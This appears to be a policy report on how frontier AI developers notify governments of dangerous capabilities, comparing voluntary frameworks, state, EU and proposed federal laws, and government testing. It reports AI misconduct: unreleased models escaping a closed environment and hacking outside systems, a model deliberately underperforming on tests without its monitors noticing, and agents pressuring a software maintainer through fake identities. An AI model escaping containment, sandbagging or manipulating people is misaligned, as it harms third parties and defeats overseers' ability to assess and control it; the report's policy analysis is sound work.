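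OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement start lower. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if the model cuts the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 taking only four weeks.

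When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is far more drastic than a notice, but in the framework's section on transparency, OpenAI promises only publication for major deployments, not a notice. If OpenAI stopped developing a model because it was too dangerous, it might never deploy the model, and the promise to publish would then never apply.

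OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides for reports to governments, but its section on incidents follows legal reporting requirements. Where the law does not require a report, OpenAI considers whether other outreach is "advisable".

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

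1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

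In this design, information about a dangerous model goes up to the board, and none of the four layers passes it on to a government. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws, which the audits could make easier to enforce. An auditor who has checked how a company monitors its models will have seen evidence of any threshold crossing the company detected. A law could require the auditor to pass that evidence to the government, which would take less time than building a new inspection service.

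### What the companies asked Congress for

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for a federal law in June 2026. Both go well beyond the accord, but they would give the government different things.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would share "appropriate" measurements of recursive self-improvement with CAISI. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would check the measurements periodically and examine highly capable models that companies use only internally. CAISI would use the findings to advise policymakers and coordinate with national security agencies. But OpenAI does not specify how often companies would send the measurements or who would decide which are appropriate.

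The blueprint limits incident reports to deployed models, so a developer might not have to report that a model had broken into another company's systems during training, and the assessors might find out only months later. CAISI also could not block a release.

Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, according to Quartz. The plan would also impose civil penalties that are based on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, so it would cover some efficient models that the older rule would miss. It is limited to companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Developers would test their models, publish summaries of the results and have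 at least one independent evaluator review them.

Anthropic's plan lists AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. Its effect on that risk would depend on how it defines deployment. If deployment means only public release, the government could stop a company from selling a model but not from using it to build the next one. Officials would also need to learn about a model in time to block it. For AI research, a law could combine OpenAI's plan, which would do more to keep officials informed, with Anthropic's, which would do more to let them act.

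The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state rules on the same risks, while Anthropic would keep those rules unless Congress passes something at least as strict. If Congress overrode state reporting requirements and gave CAISI too little money to handle the new reports, officials could know less than before.

OpenAI widened its position in September, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. Lehane wants companies to give prompt written notice when a model gets past another organisation's security during development or evaluation and materially accesses, alters or destroys that organisation's protected systems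 or confidential information. This would cover incidents before release, which the June wording seemed to leave out. But the notice would go to the affected organisation, which may have no reason to tell the government.

Lehane also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, though OpenAI was still deciding which ones. The company was developing its own framework for reporting serious cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. The framework would cover internal use. OpenAI's position changed considerably in three months, and Lehane attributes its new support for some California bills to the recent jump in capabilities.

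### How well voluntary disclosure has worked

The best recent example of voluntary disclosure is OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It told the public the next day, and a statutory process would probably not have been faster.

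OpenAI also gave warning before it was certain that its model had crossed the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed the crossing 25 days later. If the company had waited for confirmation, people outside it would have lost that time to prepare. This is a good argument for requiring developers to give notice as soon as they cannot rule out a crossing, as Anthropic's old policy did.

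However, there is less evidence from the Astra case about how developers notify governments. In August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing the model, but it did not say in either post whether it had notified an agency before telling the public. OpenAI also chose when to disclose that it had resumed a large training run. It restarted the run on 28 August and disclosed this four days later, in the September post. Unless OpenAI had told the government privately, officials would have learned of the restart too late to raise concerns beforehand.

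It is also hard to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, and let other work continue. Under the Preparedness Framework, development can resume once the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The partial pause may therefore have been consistent with the promise, but OpenAI wrote the standard and decided whether its safeguards met it.

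Anthropic's record is mixed too. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a 2024 review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it reported that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Some of this candour may depend on the policy being voluntary, since a company fined for each lapse might well have been more guarded.

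Anthropic has dropped promises that became awkward. Its original policy committed it to define the next set of thresholds before any model reached the current set, as the AI Futures blog describes. Anthropic abandoned this commitment in March 2025, arguing that capability thresholds do not come in neat levels. That may well be true, but a government that had planned around the promise would have had no recourse.

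### Why goodwill may not be enough

A developer that breaks a voluntary promise mostly risks embarrassment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic's new safety goals are not hard commitments, and that by the company's own account missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. Embarrassment can be a strong incentive when outsiders can see the failure, but it is a much weaker one for a private notice to an agency, because only the company and perhaps a few officials would know that the notice had not arrived.

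Commercial pressure adds to the problem. In September 2026 Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share offering described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. News that a model had crossed a threshold could frighten or excite investors, and either way the company would want to control its timing. Basu also cites a New York Times investigation, which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives who dismiss a warning from their own staff are unlikely to pass it on to a government.

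Anthropic cites competition as its reason for making fewer unconditional promises. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. This is a serious argument about pauses but a much weaker one about notices, because a confidential report to an agency takes little time and doesn't stop a company from training its next model. The main competitive risks are that the information leaks, or that officials respond by restricting the company that reported but not rivals that didn't.

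Notices from every developer could make some of Anthropic's promises more useful. Anthropic has committed to delay development in certain situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a situation applies. A government that received comparable reports from every frontier developer could judge this better, though it would need a lawful way to share its conclusion with Anthropic without revealing rivals' secrets.

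The AI Futures blog makes the best case for getting promises from companies early anyway. A company is more likely to write fair rules before it knows which ones will suit it than after it has a decisive model. Officials who follow developments from the start can also build expertise before a crisis, whereas a president who first hears of a dangerous system in the middle of one will probably respond badly. On this argument, a promise can be worth having even if the company may later break it, because officials will keep what they have learned in the meantime.

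Voluntary disclosure therefore seems most dependable when a company is about to release a model and wants to show that it is being careful, and least dependable for an internal model that speeds up research, because outsiders may never find out that the company kept quiet. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now argues that its own promises are enough. In an essay accompanying Anthropic's June plan, quoted by Quartz, Amodei wrote that it was time to move "beyond transparency" to binding regulation. Lehane wrote in September that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

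## What laws and bills require, and how quickly

Three American states and the European Union have enacted some of these duties, and two bills introduced in the House of Representatives in summer 2026 would add federal ones. Most of the enacted rules require a report when a company trains a model with a lot of computing power, releases a model or has a serious incident. Only one of the two bills would require a developer to report within days when its model gains a dangerous ability.

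In the table, "summaries" are confidential summaries of a company's own assessments of catastrophic risk from the models it uses internally.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Internal models | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Covered, with summaries every three months | $1 million per violation |
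| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Covered, with summaries every three months | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Covered, with summaries every three months | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
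| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Two weeks | Unclear if the model never reaches the European market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Release of a model | The Commission's AI Office | Before release | Not until release | As above, under the Act |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Unclear before release | As above, under the Act |
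| H.R. 9477 (bill) | Listed abilities, incidents and near misses | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | Covered | $2 million per day |
| H.R. 9925 (bill) | Critical safety incident, defined more broadly | New Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours | Covered, with summaries every three months | $1 million per day |

The three state laws and H.R. 9925 also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

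### Three state laws with the same gap

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including the summaries. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

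- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

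A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

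Under SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, deception is the only thing a developer must report before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a company's best model but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the company would not have to report the theft. The 24-hour rule doesn't help much, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition.

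The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adopt the same definition. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard. That saves companies from running three compliance programmes, but any theft of model weights that falls outside the definition would go unreported in all three states.

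The state laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours and California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's clock starts when the developer discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois it starts earlier, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so a company can't gain time by investigating until it is sure.

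The New York law took longest to settle. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. In Illinois, large developers do not need a published safety framework or an annual outside audit until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The clauses on incidents and summaries do not include the 2028 date, so those duties appear to start in 2027.

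The summaries are the part of these laws closest to threshold notification. If a company's assessment finds that an internal model could pose a catastrophic risk, the state should receive a summary of that finding even if nothing has gone wrong. But the duty covers "any assessment", so a company that hasn't made one has nothing to send. In California, a company can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while New York and Illinois have to agree to a change.

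The compute threshold may also leave out capable models, because capability no longer follows training compute closely. The state laws count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but none of the three states requires a report of an incident involving a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer. California and Illinois only encourage developers to report these incidents. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, which gives legislators an early chance to fix it.

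Only large developers face fines, and the fines are small relative to their revenue. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. It is too early to know whether companies are reporting what they should, because California's first anonymized annual incident report isn't due until 2027, and New York's and Illinois's follow in 2028 and 2029.

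### The European rules

The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is ten times lower. The Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, according to GPAI Safeguards, an online compliance guide. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so this notice could arrive before training has finished. None of the other laws gives officials a warning that early, but they learn from it only that a large model exists or soon will.

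Officials learn about the model's abilities later, under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The Code is voluntary, and Georgetown's CSET describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the Act. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company that signs must send the AI Office a report before it puts a model on the market, covering the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced the risks. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the report should describe the model's behaviour and any external evaluations, and that the company must update it as the risks change.

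This gives European officials a fuller account of a new model than American states are entitled to, and they receive it before the public can use the model. However, the deadline depends on the release date, so a company could spend six months using an unreleased model to build its successor and still send the report on time.

A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Other harms have later deadlines, up to 15 days. Under the follow-up duties listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

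The Code also covers more kinds of incident than the state laws do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reports that serious incidents include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, even if no one is injured. A developer could therefore have to report the hypothetical theft to the Commission within five days, though it would not have to report it to California.

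The European rules remain unclear on two points. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticises the Code for leaving open the criteria for reporting a serious incident, which gives companies some leeway. The Commission then published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*), but the template does not settle which events qualify. It is also unclear how far the Act's duties reach a model that the developer keeps to itself, because they fall on companies that put models on the European market.

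The possible fines are much larger than in the United States. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. According to GPAI Safeguards, the grace period before enforcement ended on 2 August 2026.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Despite its title, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, covers much more than incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers, using thresholds based on capability or other measures. A developer would then have seven days to report after it knows, or reasonably believes, that one of these things has happened:

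- a model has tried to evade oversight, deceive the people running it, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- somebody has stolen model weights or made a credible attempt to, or a model has tried to copy its own weights out;
- a model has abilities that could materially help attackers break into important software or infrastructure;
- a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially speed up or automate AI research;
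- a model has abilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- any of these dangers nearly caused serious harm, and only luck or an outsider prevented it.

The Secretary could add other abilities and events by regulation. Developers would have to report in less than seven days if the risk of serious harm was imminent or continuing.

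The items on hacking, weapons and AI research are threshold notifications, and they apply even to models the company has never released. The near-miss item goes further than the Frontier Model Forum would like, since the Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses. But the item is narrow and would not apply if the company's own safeguards stopped the harm.

The item on AI research has a drafting problem. On a strict reading, it excludes work that someone asked the model to do. Nearly everything a research agent does follows from an instruction, so a model could do the work of an entire research team without triggering the duty. The drafters may have meant to cover work that a model does in ordinary use, without testers making a special effort to draw the ability out. The Commerce Department could say so in the guidelines it would have to issue within 180 days.

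A company would have to report accelerated research only if it also believed that the consequences for national security or public safety could be serious. This leaves much to the company's judgement. Anthropic, however, would find it hard to argue later that the acceleration was immaterial or harmless, because it has already acknowledged that AI makes its research significantly faster, and its own plan for a federal law lists AI-accelerated development as a catastrophic risk.

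The Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report that showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving any other report. A report that a model could automate research might well fall under the 30-day deadline, since the harm would not be imminent. Congress could then wait up to 37 days, because the company would have seven days to report to the Secretary and the Secretary would have another 30 to inform Congress.

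The bill also tries to give companies less reason to stay silent. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The exceptions are for enforcing the reporting duty itself and for responding to a risk to national security or public safety. Without such protection, a company's lawyers would advise it to report as little as possible. But the exception for responding to risks is broad, and companies and agencies would probably disagree about when a response becomes regulation.

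### The FRONTIER Act

The other U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), is closer to the state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It would require developers to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. The report would state whether the incident involved internal use.

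The bill uses the states' definition of an incident but drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury. This small change closes most of the gap in the state laws. A company would have to report a theft of weights even if no one had used them, and a loss of control even if no one had been hurt.

Large developers would also send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use at least every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to a different schedule. If a company redacted a published document, it would send the Under Secretary the full version. Under SB 53, the company only has to keep the unredacted information for five years.

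The bill's weakest point is its compute threshold, which is the same 10²⁶ operations that the states use. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold by regulation, exempting more models, but could not lower it. If developers keep getting more capability from less compute, capable models could fall below the threshold, and officials would be unable to include them by regulation.

Tests alone could trigger one duty in the bill. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside assessor. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, an assessor who found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. Because the assessor makes the referral,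 the developer's incentive to keep quiet matters less. But officials would hear only about the most extreme cases, and referrals would not start soon, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire an assessor.

According to the same summary, the bill would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties, and its sponsors meant this to cover SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports instead. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to receive reports. If the state duties ended as soon as the bill became law, companies could go half a year without having to report incidents to anyone in the United States.

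Neither House bill had become law by early December 2026. The official entry for H.R. 9477 still shows the version introduced in June. The Senate bill, the Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061), was introduced on 21 July and is meant to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on it after its introduction. All three bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

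### Which duties begin with an ability

Neither California nor New York counts the emergence of an ability as an incident, so a company that discovers its new model can design a pathogen has no incident to report. Yet California's legislators seem to have wanted early warning of dangerous abilities. They wrote in SB 53's opening findings that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", and New York's legislators used almost the same words.

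No state law requires a developer to report a threshold crossing when it happens. The laws do require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use and, when they release a model, a summary of their risk assessments. The public should therefore learn of a crossing when the model is released, and the state should learn of it from a summary if the developer has assessed a model in internal use.

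California's SB 53 can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the state can fine it if it does not. If a company's framework promised to notify a government within a week of a model crossing a capability threshold, the state's Attorney General could enforce that promise. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise leaving the promise out. But if a company removed such a promise and the change was material, it would have to publish the change and its justification within 30 days, so outsiders would at least notice.

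The European rules come closest to a capability trigger among existing laws, because signatories must update their reports as risks evolve. Executive Order 14409, on government testing before release, also selects models by their cyber abilities. Of the two House bills, H.R. 9477 has capability triggers for hacking, weapons and AI research, while H.R. 9925's only trigger is the assessor's referral.

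The Institute for Progress (IFP), which published Fist and colleagues' report, wants companies to voluntarily share figures on how much of their research AI does. It would legally require public disclosure only of information about managing risk. It expects the two House bills to work well for reports to the government about internal models. This division is sensible for the public, who do not need every internal measurement, but less convincing for officials, who cannot judge a company's account of its risks without some of the figures behind it.

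### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment inside the company and broke into other organisations' computer systems. IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Only SB 53 was in force at the time, but the RAISE Act defines reportable incidents in the same way.

The texts largely support IFP. Nobody stole the model's weights. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but IFP mentions no deaths or injuries, and nothing in its account suggests damage near $1 billion.

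The clause on deception is less clear. A model that escapes by exploiting a software flaw bypasses a control without misleading anyone, but if it also disguised its activity to evade OpenAI's monitoring, that would be deception. The exception for tests would not necessarily help OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to provoke this kind of deception, not tests of hacking skill. California would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. It could reasonably argue this, since the law lists cyberattacks without human oversight as one route to catastrophe. So IFP's conclusion is right unless the models deceived OpenAI, in which case the company may have had to report within 15 days.

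California could also have learned of the incident from a confidential summary. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from its internal models after the escape, it had to send the state a summary of that assessment by about October, on the standard schedule. The summary could have arrived with a delay of up to three months and might have contained little about the incident.

Both House bills would probably have covered the incident. Under H.R. 9925, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report a loss of control. The bill doesn't define that term, but models attacking other organisations against the company's wishes would seem to qualify. Under H.R. 9477, the attempt to gain unauthorised access would have been enough to require a report, with a deadline of seven days or less.

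H.R. 9477 might also have produced a warning before the escape. Models that can escape like this have abilities that could materially help attackers, and the bill's seven-day period would have started when OpenAI reasonably believed its models had those abilities. Officials might not have done anything useful with the notice, but they would have known that the models existed.

### How far a model moves before the deadline

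Suppose a measurable ability doubles every 120 days, about the pace Anthropic estimates for the length of software tasks its models can complete. After t days, the ability has grown by a factor of 2^(t/120). If progress were ten times faster, the ability would double every 12 days and the factor would be 2^(t/12).

| Delay | Growth when ability doubles every 120 days | Growth when progress is ten times faster |
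|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2% | 1.2 times |
| 7 days | 4% | 1.5 times |
| 15 days | 9% | 2.4 times |
| 30 days | 19% | 5.7 times |
| 90 days | 68% | 181 times |

At the slower pace, setting the deadline at three days rather than 15 makes little difference for threshold notification. The extra 12 days allow about seven percentage points of growth, which is less than the uncertainty in most measurements of ability. Short deadlines are still worth having for incidents, because a thief with stolen weights or a model loose on a network can do a lot of damage in 12 days.

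Reporting deadlines also matter if a company waits before using a new model, as Anthropic does for 14 days. If California applied its 15-day deadline to threshold crossings, a report on a model that crossed on the day training ended could arrive a day after Anthropic began using the model for research. A seven-day deadline would leave officials a week before that use began, and a 72-hour deadline would leave them 11 days.

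When a deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. OpenAI was in doubt about Astra for 25 days, longer than any of the American deadlines, and even under H.R. 9477 the deadline starts only when a company reasonably believes that its model has the ability. A two-week deadline that started when the company could no longer rule the ability out could produce an earlier warning than a 72-hour deadline that started at confirmation.

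Quarterly summaries would fall much further behind. At ten times the pace, a summary could describe a model seven and a half doublings, or a factor of 181, behind the current one. A summary that outdated would be of little use for making decisions. The figure of 181 is not a forecast. Nobody has observed progress at that rate, and shortages of computing power would probably slow it before it had continued for 90 days.

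A deadline has to shrink in proportion to the doubling time to keep the loss constant. If 68% growth between summaries is acceptable now, officials would need a summary every nine days if growth were ten times faster. Few companies could write a careful assessment that often, and few agencies could read one from each developer. Officials would do better to receive a few standard measurements automatically and require a separate notice whenever a model crosses a threshold.

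An agency could also shorten the interval between summaries when progress speeds up, if the law allowed it. The summary clauses in the three state laws and H.R. 9925 don't give agencies this power. They leave it to the developer to propose a different schedule, and the developer whose models are improving fastest has little reason to propose a shorter interval.

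## Government testing before release

All of these rules depend on the developer's own account of its model. Government staff can instead run the model themselves before the public can use it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, does this under agreements with individual companies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second channel, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), for models with strong hacking abilities. Both channels are voluntary, and neither guarantees that officials will see a model while its developer is using it only internally.

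### What testers can find out for themselves

A developer may never provide a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one. According to Fortune (2025), this broke commitments the company had made to the US government. If a government agency had tested the model before release, it would at least have had its own results.

Government testers can also choose their own tests instead of relying on the developer's. They can run the same tests on several companies' models and draw on classified knowledge that no company has, such as how a foreign weapons programme works.

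What government testers learn depends heavily on which version of the model they get. According to OpenAI's paper *GPT-6 Astra*, expert testers found that without its safeguards the model could break into well-defended web browsers through previously unknown flaws. The version that went on sale in September 2026 refuses to write code that demonstrates an attack on a software flaw, so a tester with only that version might conclude that the model was fairly harmless. A thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, so officials need to know what the model can do without them.

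A capable model might also hide its abilities from testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly in tests without the monitors noticing. The setting was artificial, and OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. But OpenAI's monitors could read the model's written reasoning, and government testers who saw only its answers would be less likely to catch it. They therefore have good reason to ask for the reasoning and the developer's own test results along with the model. Giving them more material would also increase what a spy or competitor could steal from them.

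### CAISI's agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary testing arrangements under President Biden (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*). Axios called the May agreements a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

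The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified environments, and do joint research with the companies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

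Evaluators from other agencies can take part in testing and give feedback through TRAINS, a taskforce of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. This is useful because people who know how to test a language model rarely know which answers would help someone build a weapon.

The announcement gives no minimum period of access and doesn't commit companies to submit every model. Outside testers in general get anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 working days. A count of 40 evaluations is therefore weak evidence of how thorough each one was.

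In June, Gizmodo covered a Wall Street Journal report of a directive limiting what CAISI could publish. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) responded to reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models altogether. There is a reasonable case for withholding details that would help attackers, but a summary of the results would reveal much less and could help outsiders check a developer's claims.

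Some public work continued. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's report on the release, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), now gives the centre's name as CAISSI.

### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation, and it has been more open about some of its results. On 4 August 2026, it disclosed that AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) describes the most serious of the 19 cases the institute catalogued, in which an agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer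 of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

These findings give the public evidence that does not depend on a developer's candour. Government testing also carries risks, since the agents misbehaved on the real internet during the institute's tests. An agency that asks for models without safeguards needs to isolate them at least as well as the developer does, and OpenAI's isolation failed in July.

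### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The benchmark includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and, where appropriate, defence officials. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

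The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, outside organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The text places the 30 days before the release to partners, although several news accounts describe them as leading up to public release. If a company gives a model to selected partners two months before it goes on public sale, the government could get it up to three months before the public does. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered two days would also comply.

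In May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, Trump rejected an earlier draft that had a 90-day period, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. That is plausible if testing can overlap with a company's other preparations for launch. Waiting 90 days would have hurt companies because models improve so quickly.

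The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or do most of a company's research, would not qualify unless it was also good at cyberattacks. CAISI's agreements, the older channel, cover national security risks more broadly, so they are still better suited to those dangers.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that although a developer can refuse to hand over a model, it can't refuse the label, because the NSA applies a test that the company can neither see nor contest. The law firm Wilson Sonsini makes a similar point on its WSGR Data Advisor blog and adds that the order sets no deadline for officials to answer a developer. But the NSA can't run its benchmark on a model it doesn't have, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the order doesn't specify how the government would obtain one from a company that refused. A reliable judgement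 before release therefore also depends on the developer's cooperation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-sponsored research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory serve as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The paper also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order leaves undefined.

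Under both proposals, developers still couldn't train their models to pass the benchmark, which is the main advantage of keeping it secret. An extra assessor would take time out of a 30-day window, but could review the benchmark in advance and examine only disputed results during the window.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. The official would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

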